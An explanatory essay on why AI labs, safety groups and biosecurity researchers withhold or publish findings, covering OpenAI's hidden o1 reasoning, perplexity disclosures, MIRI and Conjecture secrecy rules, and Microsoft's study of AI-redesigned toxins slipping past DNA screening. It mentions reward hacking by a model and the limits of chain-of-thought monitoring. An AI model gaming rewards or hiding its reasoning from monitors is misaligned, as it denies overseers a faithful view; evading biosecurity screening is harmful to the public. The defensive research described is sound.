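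The last step follows only if publishing the raw text would create pressure to clean it up. Otherwise, OpenAI could show the text to users and still not train on it. Such pressure is plausible, because customers would complain about offensive passages, journalists would quote them, and somebody at the company would eventually ask the engineers to prevent them. But the pressure would come from showing the text to millions of people, so it gives OpenAI little reason to refuse a few outside researchers who agree not to publish embarrassing extracts.

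Some readers also saw a contradiction in the announcement. OpenAI wrote that it could not train "policy compliance" onto the chain of thought, but also that integrating its policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach the model human values. Both statements could be true if OpenAI taught the model its rules and how to reason about them, without rewarding or punishing particular sentences in the reasoning. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how it separated the two. Outsiders would have a better chance of finding out if they could read the raw chain of thought.

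OpenAI did publish safety results for the new model. On a set of difficult prompts that included jailbreaks, the share of safe answers rose from 71.4% for GPT-4o, an earlier model, to 93.4% for o1-preview. OpenAI also reported seeing reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. But OpenAI said the value of monitoring the chain of thought depends on it being "faithful and legible", and users who see only a summary cannot check this themselves.

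OpenAI also had a competitive reason to hide the model's raw reasoning. Raw reasoning from a strong model is good training material for a weaker one, and a rival could collect it by asking many questions. A summary gives the rival less to copy. OpenAI admitted that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them partly by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from it in its answers.

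According to *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), ChatGPT users still saw only summaries of the raw reasoning in May 2026, while developers who used such models through an API received an encrypted copy of it. Providers therefore already send the full text to their customers' computers and withhold only the key needed to read it. Technical obstacles would probably not prevent them from giving vetted researchers access.

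### OpenAI's disclosures in 2026

In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised that the company would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles changed (Altman, 2026). He did not mention publishing research, which both the founding announcement and the Charter had discussed. He also called the company's old worry about releasing GPT-2 "misplaced".

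OpenAI nevertheless made two unusual disclosures later that year. One was a set of 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it published in October and announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with formal proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians can test a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it, so OpenAI could let outsiders verify the results while keeping the model private. By contrast, outsiders usually need the model, or detailed records of its behaviour, to test a claim that it is safe.

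The other disclosure revealed more about how OpenAI's models were improving. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published pretraining measurements for its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates the disclosure to 22 November. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies usually guard such data as trade secrets.

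The measure is perplexity. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If it gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Pachocki gave losses (lower is better) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model with which OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. He expected more "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%, but wrote that he did not know what they would be.

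He wanted developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One milestone he suggested was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring tools. He also expected the main current methods of auditing models to work less well as models improved. If those methods include chain-of-thought monitoring, one of OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's reasoning will also weaken.

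Pachocki conceded that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but wrote that this concern was "outweighed by the urgency of establishing shared safety measures". He favored publishing because it could help prevent accidents. Misuse played little part in his reasoning, although he mentioned that recent models had gained powerful cybersecurity abilities.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi thanked OpenAI for sharing the figures even though doing so hurt the company. He quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, who was glad OpenAI had published them, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who said OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic had.

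Turning the figures into a common limit would be difficult. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which other companies don't have, and companies divide text into tokens in different ways. A model with longer tokens predicts more text at each step, so its loss per token can be higher even if it is no worse. Thezvi reported a concern that OpenAI had not corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

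Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on OpenAI's chart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 might therefore have let progress continue unchecked over that period.

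Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, which is *c* in the GPT-4 report's curve. If it were 0.60 for this dataset, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Pachocki warned that small gains near that lowest score could correspond to large leaps in ability, so developers would not know where to put the limit even if they had the right metric.

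The essay is a valuable disclosure but hard to check, because OpenAI chose the dataset, ran the measurements and used them to argue for a policy it wanted. An independent evaluator could test every company's model on the same private text, and measuring loss per character would remove much of the problem with tokens. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the proposal, and PYMNTS noted that Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date.

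### DeepMind's embargo

Modern AI relies heavily on research that Google published, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has had more than two million users in 190 countries, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. By 2023, Google had started sharing papers only after turning the work into products, according to a press report relayed by Slashdot (2023).

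In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the report, saying that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad.

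DeepMind replied, in the newspaper's paraphrase, that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. It did not cite the risk of misuse in that reply. An embargo on a new training method mainly lets Google use the method before its rivals can, unlike an embargo in coordinated disclosure, which gives a vendor time to repair a flaw.

Suppressing unflattering comparisons is harder to defend, because it mainly protects Google's reputation. This is especially true of comparisons about safety, since outsiders may have no other way to learn that one of Gemini's safeguards fails more often than a rival's, whereas they can usually discover that Gemini is worse at mathematics.

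Sherwood News also relayed a claim that DeepMind had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such a paper would embarrass a competitor, so commercial interest doesn't obviously explain the decision, though DeepMind may have feared that OpenAI would respond in kind. If the weaknesses were security flaws, DeepMind would also have had a good reason to tell OpenAI privately first, but that would justify only a delay in publishing.

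Anita Schjøll Abildgaard runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that builds AI for scientists. She told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. She was guessing about future decisions, and her company stands to gain from free research. The reported restrictions mostly concerned Gemini and its competitors, so work on protein structures might still be published. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu in August 2026. Kavukcuoglu presumably now has the final say over such rules.

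### Anthropic's caution about speeding up AI

Anthropic gave a different reason for generally not publishing capabilities research. It did not want to accelerate progress in AI capabilities, according to *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The same essay described the company's "steady stream of safety-oriented research" as having broad value for the AI community. Of the three companies' policies, this one most clearly separates safety from capabilities research.

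Anthropic withholds methods that could speed up the whole field mainly because it worries about accidents. If AI systems become more powerful faster than people learn to control them, publishing such methods could do harm even if no reader means any. The concern is reasonable, but Anthropic also sells access to its models, and it later released some, including Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. A strong product shows rivals what is possible and pushes them to catch up, so keeping the methods secret slows the field less than it would if Anthropic released no such models. It still slows the field somewhat, because rivals have to work out the methods themselves. Anthropic would now have good commercial reasons to keep its methods secret even if it no longer worried about speed.

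By 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly calling for the industry to "pace the frontier", with common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Yet when OpenAI released its pretraining figures that November, Hindustan Times noted that none were available from other laboratories. Anthropic could argue that publishing its own figures would encourage a race, which would fit its 2023 position. But companies can't agree to limit progress unless they tell at least a trusted third party how much progress they have made.

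### Whether safety research stayed open

The companies have kept publishing safety work and in some ways have made it easier to publish. OpenAI promised in *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment researchers' blog, to share ideas that were too early or too narrow for a full paper and would otherwise have gone unpublished. Google DeepMind (2025) described its partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and named outside firms that examine its systems.

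Safety documents about new products have been less dependable. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the card had still not appeared, a week after a spokesperson called it "forthcoming". In August, when British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust, Fortune (2025) reported that the card had come three weeks after the model and was six pages long. OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late. Both companies published the documents eventually, but people were already using the products while the safety information was missing.

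Even when the companies publish safety results on time, they often withhold what outsiders need to check them. OpenAI published o1's scores on jailbreak tests but hid the model's raw reasoning. It also described how it had looked for test questions in GPT-4's training data but did not release the data. This is only partial openness by Navaie's standard of hostile outside checking.

Safety research is also difficult to separate from capabilities research. Pachocki published pretraining loss for the sake of safety, though it measures how capable a model is becoming. Interpretability research can help people control a model or improve it. A company that sorts its papers into safety and capabilities research has to make many such judgements, and its commercial interests may influence them.

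A count of papers over the years would test the defenders' claim better than anecdotes do. OpenAI's statements of principle from 2015, 2018 and 2026 contain no such figures, and the number of published papers alone could mislead. Suppose a laboratory's researchers ask to publish 50 safety papers one year and 120 two years later, and it publishes 40 and then 60. It has published more papers, but the share it approved has fallen from 80% to 50%. Outsiders can't calculate that share because only the laboratory knows how many requests it turned down.

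### Whether misuse is a cover for commercial secrecy

With the staged release of GPT-2 included, the decisions and their stated reasons look like this:

| Year | Decision | Stated reason | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI expects to publish less | Safety and security | Security; misuse, accidents or both |
| 2019 | OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Misuse |
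| 2023 | OpenAI withholds GPT-4's size, data and methods | Competition and safety | Competition; misuse, accidents or both |
| 2023 | Anthropic explains why it rarely publishes capabilities research | Avoiding faster progress | Mainly accidents |
| 2024 | OpenAI hides o1's raw reasoning | User experience, competition, monitoring | Competition and accidents |
| 2025 | DeepMind delays or blocks some papers | Strategic and competitive interests | Competition |
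| 2026 | OpenAI publishes its pretraining losses | Shared safety measures outweigh competition | Accidents, at a cost to competitiveness |

Only the GPT-2 decision was clearly based on concerns about misuse. From 2023, OpenAI openly cited competition as a reason to withhold research, and DeepMind reportedly did the same in 2025. These later decisions weaken the criticism that the companies use misuse as a cover for commercial motives, because the companies admitted those motives and hardly mentioned misuse.

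A weaker version of the criticism holds up better. In 2023 and 2024 OpenAI gave both safety and competition as reasons for a single decision, without explaining what it would have published if only one of them had applied. Citing safety made the secrecy sound more responsible, but outsiders couldn't tell how much safety had influenced the decision. OpenAI could have avoided suspicion by giving a reason for each item it withheld. For GPT-4, it might have cited competition for withholding the model's size and described a specific danger for anything it considered unsafe to reveal.

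Safety and commercial motives may also be hard to separate inside the company. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it must be at the cutting edge to do good. A researcher who believes the same of her employer can withhold a method for the sake of safety and protect the company's revenue at the same time. Even if she is sincere, that doesn't show that the secrecy makes anyone safer, and outsiders still need a way to check.

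How long a lab keeps a detail secret could help show why it does so, since fear of misuse should fade once a method is common knowledge. Pachocki's essay, which came out more than three and a half years after GPT-4's release, included the model's loss but not its size. By then OpenAI's newer models were far ahead of GPT-4, so its size would have been little use to criminals or competitors. OpenAI may have had no particular reason to publish it.

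## Safety organisations that keep their own research private

Anthropic held back its capabilities research partly because it feared speeding up the field. Some smaller organisations have been similarly cautious with their safety research, because they fear that alignment work could help others build dangerous systems sooner.

To make an AI system's goals reliable, researchers have to understand how it learns and reasons, and that understanding can also help engineers make it more capable. For example, a researcher investigating why a model pursues the wrong goal might find that its training procedure wastes most of the computing power. If she publishes the finding because it explains the failure, engineers at several companies could remove the waste and train much stronger models on the same computers before anyone knows how to control models that strong.

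Any harm from publishing this research would be accidental, so the usual precautions against attackers don't help much. Checking a reader's identity and purpose won't exclude an engineer at a respectable company who wants to build a better product. Nobody can withdraw a better training method once it is published, whereas a developer can block a published jailbreak. Other researchers may also build on an idea for years before it makes any system more powerful, so its discoverer may never learn what it led to.

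### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that has long studied the theory of AI alignment. *2018 update* (Soares, 2018) announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. There were exceptions, and at least one researcher joined on the understanding that his work would stay public.

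Soares described MIRI's work as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700. Students can think about it clearly today because later mathematicians sorted out the concepts. He believed AI researchers were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal.

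MIRI was also writing software. It wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks. The new method would be just as widely applicable but easier to understand and align. MIRI did not aim to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency, but if it had succeeded, other developers might well have found ways to make the new method fast.

Soares used two comparisons to explain why he couldn't tell in advance whether success would be dangerous. In the harmless case, alignment theory would resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. For a number between 1.9 and 2.1, it gives a square root between about 1.37 and 1.45. This protects against hidden rounding errors but doesn't speed up any calculation, so it would not help anyone build a more powerful AI. If alignment theory turned out like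 this, Soares wanted MIRI to spread it as widely as possible.

An alignment theory could be dangerous if it resembled probability theory. Engineers can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability, but the researchers who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. An alignment theory that researchers used in this way could start new lines of capabilities research that its discoverers had not foreseen.

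This argument depends on how soon artificial general intelligence arrives. If existing methods are about to produce it, MIRI's ideas have little time to influence those methods, and Soares accepted that the danger would then matter less. But MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it arrived soon.

Several of his reasons had little to do with danger. He wanted researchers to spend their time on new work rather than on explaining it, and he doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-finished ideas. He compared MIRI's output to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, hundreds of pages that most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

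Soares also thought that working in public made researchers timid, because they tended to back away from ideas that might help capabilities before thinking them through. Researchers reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and wait to assess its dangers until they wanted to release it more widely. The evidence for this benefit is thin, because the researchers were judging their own productivity and a retreat removes many other distractions.

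Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to attract and assess recruits, and to show donors that its work deserved support. Researchers elsewhere would lose insights they could have built on, and MIRI would lose their feedback. Keeping secrets would also take effort and cause social difficulties. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial and planned to offset only some of the harm to recruitment. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three more research staff than at the time of its 2017 fundraiser, but MIRI had announced the policy only in November 2018, so the figure is weak evidence of its effect.

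The loss of feedback was probably the most serious drawback. Soares acknowledged that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. A group in that position depends heavily on critics to find its mistakes.

He predicted that the policy would considerably speed up MIRI's research. Outsiders can't test this, because they don't know what MIRI found in private or what it would have found in public. MIRI later turned to public communication about the dangers of AI, which in 2018 it had been content to leave to others, but that change doesn't show whether privacy helped or hindered the research. If some of the private work failed, other groups may unknowingly repeat the failures.

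### Conjecture's written rules

Conjecture is an AI company led by Connor Leahy, who trained a copy of GPT-2 in 2019. It shared MIRI's worry but published detailed rules for its staff, the *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy applies only to information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence. It explicitly excludes information that would only damage the company's reputation, which removes one common excuse for secrecy.

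Every project had one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to move it to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Every project member and the infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Not applicable |

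As coordinator, Leahy had access to every secret and private project and decided whether a leak was intentional. Anyone who leaked intentionally would lose their job. Conjecture was considering people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for the panel of outsiders.

Conjecture restricted information even among its own staff, and justified this with arithmetic. If each of *n* people independently keeps a secret with probability *q*, the chance that all of them do is *q*^*n*. With *q* = 0.95, a secret known to 30 people has a 21% chance of staying secret, while one known to five people has a 77% chance. Dividing the same 30 people into six separate projects would not reduce the overall chance of a leak, but each leak would expose one project instead of all six.

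The rules made it much easier to hide a project than to release it. Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Any technical or conceptual project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" was secret by default. To release a secret project, its members had to agree unanimously at each of two stages. If each member has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, a team of five reaches unanimity 59% of the time and a team of 15 only 21% of the time. A reader who replied to Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* pointed out that the more people know a secret, the harder it is to relax the restriction. Widely known secrets are also the most likely to leak anyway.

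Another reader, from the organisation Lightcone, expected that consulting outsiders would make decisions take months instead of days. The reader also worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, since no one else would know all the secrets, and suggested giving a second person full access. They proposed deadlines for the coordinator, such as two days to decide whether a team could add a collaborator.

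Conjecture was cautious even about published methods. It told staff not to reveal that the company was using, or even interested in, a known technique for training networks faster, because doing so might draw attention to the technique. If someone asked directly, staff were supposed to admit that they were following a policy of hiding some things. But Conjecture also advised them that it was usually easier and safer not to imply that any hidden work existed. Both pieces of advice are difficult to follow together in an ordinary conversation with a colleague from another organisation.

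Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, wrote in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) that he entered alignment research fairly convinced of the need for secrecy but turned against it after seeing it in practice. He would still hide a technique that made training 100 times faster, but thought strong secrecy norms should be reserved for exceptional cases. He blamed the problems he saw on ordinary social dynamics and errors of judgement rather than bad intentions.

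Millidge wanted strong empirical evidence before anyone called an idea hazardous. The idea would have to advance capabilities by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and work on real systems at scale. It would also have to be new to the field and have no particular value for safety. Conjecture had required only that an idea could conceivably advance capabilities. Much of an alignment group's work probably meets Conjecture's standard but not Millidge's.

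Millidge's standard would miss some dangerous ideas. The first parts of a new approach to AI may perform worse than existing systems until someone has invented the rest, so they would fail his test of whether an idea works at scale. Running that test can also be expensive, and it may complete the advance that the researchers wanted to avoid. Because he would exempt ideas that help safety, his standard would never justify hiding the kind of alignment theory that worried MIRI.

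His essay gives one former employee's judgement of secrecy norms in general as well as Conjecture's. The company planned to review its policy every quarter. One reader asked for a public update after six months, but noted that Conjecture might have trouble giving one without leaking information.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

The dispute over publishing interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, intensified after the release of H3, a new design for language models. Some safety researchers on Twitter worried that H3 was a capabilities advance from interpretability research. Lawrence Chan recalled in the discussion of *Interpretability externalities case study* that this worry led to a conversation with Marius Hobbhahn and then to an essay on the subject. Chan didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much.

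Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that the answer varies with each piece of work, depending on how easily it advances alignment compared with how much it could advance capabilities. They recommended widely publishing work with little potential to advance capabilities, and at first showing work with high potential only to a few trusted people and organisations.

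An invented example shows why this comparison is hard. Suppose that publishing a paper would help safety researchers finish their work two weeks sooner. The paper would most likely do nothing for capabilities, but there is a small chance that it would bring dangerous systems forward by a year. On average, publishing then gains time if that chance is below about 4% (2 weeks ÷ 52 weeks) and loses time if it is higher. Few researchers could say confidently whether the chance for their own paper was 1% or 10%.

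Commenters on *Interpretability externalities case study* observed that most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks eventually lose to simpler methods with more computing power. Their exceptions included attention, which lets a model give more weight to the earlier words that matter for the next one, and skip connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers. Language models everywhere now depend on these few exceptions, so a low success rate doesn't make the risk negligible.

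*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives more direct evidence that studying models can improve them. It credits the study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements, including work on "attention sinks", words that receive a lot of attention for no obvious reason. The author uses this to answer critics who find interpretability useless, and urges researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. If they do, Hobbhahn and Chan's rule would keep more of their work private. But many of the attention analyses were informal and relied on intuition, while the most prominent interpretability studies are structured, so the analyses are weaker evidence about the papers that safety researchers usually publish.

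A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* saw no reason for special caution about interpretability. The commenter thought researchers in any field could reasonably withhold a result they strongly suspect will advance capabilities. This is persuasive if interpretability results are no more likely than others to help capabilities. But a company trying to build artificial general intelligence as fast as possible would probably be glad to hire people who understand how its models work.

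Openness has let researchers from competing institutions work together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many smaller groups to set out the field's unsolved problems. Under rules like Conjecture's, each contributor would first have had to check which of their own unsolved problems they could mention. Openness also helps people outside AI safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that interpretability can help biologists understand the patterns AI models find in DNA and protein sequences. Those biologists would be unlikely to belong to a small circle of trusted alignment researchers.

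Such a circle could span several organisations. Its members would share research freely with each other and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. They would still receive much of the criticism that MIRI gave up. But Conjecture's arithmetic also applies here, and a circle of 30 people who are each 95% reliable will probably leak. The circle would also tend to exclude newcomers, who have had no chance to earn trust.

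### Testing MIRI's policy with a review committee

MIRI, Conjecture, and Hobbhahn and Chan all leave much of the decision about sharing findings to the people who did the research. Navaie proposes a review committee on which an independent reviewer and an outside expert would share that decision with them. Critics can object that the committee is not independent enough, or that a restriction has outlived its review date. For claims that may justify deploying a system, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review medical experiments.

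If the committee can't complete all five parts of its written case for secrecy, the material would presumably become public. MIRI's 2018 announcement was a general policy and did not concern any particular result, but the reasons in it can be set against the five parts:

| Required element | What MIRI offered in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale | Capabilities researchers in general, by routes that are hard to predict |
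| How plausible and serious the harm is | "Quite plausible", with no estimate for a particular result |
| Whether redaction or controlled access would be enough | The option of sharing some findings with trusted groups later |
| The level of disclosure | Internal only, unless MIRI decides otherwise |
| A date or condition for reconsidering | None, though MIRI expected to judge better in future |

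MIRI's policy fails this test because it sets no date for reconsidering and requires no outside reviewer. It also reverses the burden of proof. Under Navaie's procedure, somebody must make a case for withholding a result, whereas MIRI's researchers could withhold one by doing nothing.

The test is unfair to MIRI in some respects. Its first element assumes an attacker, but MIRI feared people who meant no harm. A committee could adapt that element by asking what kind of laboratory would build on the result and what the laboratory could then do. Navaie also asks much less of researchers doing exploratory work, who need only label their conjectures, record their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Much of MIRI's research was at that stage, and researchers have no duty to write up every half-formed idea.

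The harder disagreement is about uncertainty. Soares thought nobody could predict where a deep insight would lead, so MIRI should be prepared to wait a very long time before releasing one. A committee that withheld research only when someone could identify a specific route to harm would therefore release some of the insights he worried about most. But if unpredictability alone justifies secrecy, MIRI could withhold almost any theoretical result, and no evidence could show that it had withheld too much.

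A committee would not have had to disrupt the private discussions that MIRI valued. Researchers could have talked freely among themselves and brought in the reviewers only when they had a finished result, which is also when Soares wanted researchers to consider its dangers. The public log might then have recorded only that MIRI was withholding one result about optimisation, which three people had approved the decision, and that they would reconsider it in two years.

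Conjecture came closer to this arrangement, with its written access lists and quarterly reviews. But it planned to consult outsiders only before making something public, so they could prevent a release but not a decision to keep something secret. Navaie would require an outsider's signature on the decision to withhold.

Nobody has yet shown that Navaie's committee would work. Navaie tested a system for scoring research papers on eight papers, with a second person checking three, but did not test the committee on a real decision. Unlike MIRI's policy, the proposal requires showing the dangerous idea to an outside expert, and the experts best able to judge whether an idea would improve AI systems may well work for the companies that build them.

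## Withheld findings in research on AI and biological weapons

MIRI and Conjecture mostly worried about engineers who meant no harm, whereas the main worry in biology is attackers. Scientists were debating what information to withhold from attackers long before anyone worried about language models.

In late 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, wanted to publish experiments on how the H5N1 bird flu virus might spread between mammals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the methods. Many flu researchers objected that laboratories monitoring the virus in the wild needed the details to recognise a dangerous change.

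The obvious compromise was to send the full papers only to people who needed them. Someone would have had to choose recipients in many countries, safeguard the material, and comply with each country's laws on exports and public records. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, experts doubted that anyone could arrange this quickly. The following month the board reversed its advice after reading revised manuscripts, and the journals published both papers in full that year. Restricted sharing was never tried because no institution existed to run it, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the details from attackers.

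### DNA screening and AI-redesigned proteins

A team led by Microsoft faced a similar choice a decade later and eventually built the kind of system that was missing in 2012.

Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialised companies and receive it within days. Careful companies first check who the customer is and use screening software to see whether the ordered sequence resembles a known toxin or pathogen. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether this software would still recognise a dangerous protein after an AI tool had redesigned it. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann redesigned one well-known toxin on a computer, and two DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran thousands of the results through their screening software. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the redesigned sequences passed undetected.

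The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that a White House biosecurity official who saw the first paper advised the team against distributing it. The researchers instead borrowed a procedure from computer security, in which a small emergency team fixes a flaw before the public hears of it. Jake Beal of RTX BBN, which makes screening software, asked whom they could safely tell. The researchers decided to include anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours, because such people were already close enough to the problem. In the earlier formula, *p* was nearly 1 for them, so telling them added almost no risk.

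The team then widened the test to 72 proteins, including 62 toxins under export controls or similar restrictions and ten viral proteins. Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that they generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand redesigned versions of each. They used software to predict which versions would still work, then compared how many of those the screening tools flagged before and after an update.

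Before the update, the tools' performance varied greatly, and in some cases a tool flagged barely any of the versions that mattered most. After the update, the tools caught 97% of those versions on average, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint (a paper posted before peer review). They published the final paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* in October 2025.

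The 97% is a mean, so it doesn't show how well each tool did. Three tools at 99% and a fourth at 91% would produce the same number. It also depends on computer predictions of which redesigned proteins would work, and testing those predictions in a laboratory would have meant making possible toxins. Several authors worked for companies that make DNA or screening software, so they were partly evaluating products they had just helped to repair.

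A follow-up by the same team, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave four of the updated tools a harder test. Two performed robustly without further changes, and the other two improved after more upgrades. The earlier updates therefore seem to have helped without fully fixing the problem. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the authors, wants someone to repeat the original study every six months, because the AI design tools it used were already two years old when it was published.

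### Two years from discovery to publication

People learned about the weakness in stages:

| Date | Who learned of it |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Two DNA makers and a few trusted contacts, including some in government; later the makers of screening software |
| About July 2024 | The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries |
| December 2024 | The public, through a preprint that left out much of the data |
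| October 2025 | Readers of *Science*, with more data, and approved applicants for the rest |

Microsoft says it delayed public disclosure until the protections were in place and widely adopted. This explains the delay up to the summer of 2024 better than the delay after it. According to Wittmann, the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two of the discovery, though it covered only one toxin and the team still had to find out whether it worked for others. The researchers wrote the first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent one and a half to two years working out what they could responsibly publish.

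The early secrecy was probably worthwhile, because this flaw resembled a software bug more than most biological dangers do. A few toolmakers could write the fix and a few dozen companies could install it. Commey's formula for an embargo gives a rough idea of the advantage. Suppose companies take three months on average to install a fix (μ = 4 per year) and attackers would take two years to find the flaw (λ = 0.5). A one-year embargo then works about 88% of the time, compared with 11% in the earlier example. These rates are invented, and the two-year figure may be too optimistic, because Horvitz and Wittmann found the flaw with free software while preparing a workshop example. If attackers also needed only three months, the embargo would work half the time.

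Better screening tools only help if DNA makers use them. In 2024 the US government drew up a framework intended to steer federal research money towards companies that screen, but Diggans said in October 2025 that the framework was being rewritten. He and Wittmann both warned against treating the DNA industry as the only barrier to misuse.

### Who may see the withheld data

The team consulted governments, biosecurity organisations and technical experts about what to publish. Some thought researchers should never share such information because the possible consequences were so severe, while others thought nobody could build defences without it. In the manuscript it first sent to *Science*, the team withheld sensitive details and explained why, but the peer reviewers asked for some of them anyway.

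Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, works for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that promotes safe biological research. She said that for each item, the authors asked what someone could do with it that they couldn't already do with the same free tools. This led them to include a good deal in the *Science* paper that the preprint had left out. People who had signed a set of voluntary commitments on responsible protein design told her that the data made the argument much more convincing than in earlier papers on the subject, which had often contained little data.

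The authors sorted what remained into three tiers of increasing risk. The first contains the redesigned sequences, the second adds the record of which ones the tools flagged, and the third contains the code. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers apply to IBBIS for access, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides. Successful applicants must sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms before they receive anything.

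Alexanian said the authors wanted most legitimate applicants to get in. Applicants without a recognisable institution can explain why they have none, and the committee gives anyone it refuses a list of reasons, which they can dispute. This should make the scheme fairer to small defenders than an informal circle of trusted colleagues, although nobody has yet published figures on how many people apply and how many succeed.

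The restrictions can end "when risks subside", but Microsoft gives no date and no test for deciding when that has happened. Navaie's procedure requires a date or condition for reconsidering, and this condition is so loose that the committee could keep the data closed forever. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme in perpetuity, so the committee has the money to do this. One possible test is whether all the main screening tools now catch the restricted sequences. If they did, an attacker would learn little about current tools from the record of past misses, though the sequences might still be dangerous at companies that don't screen.

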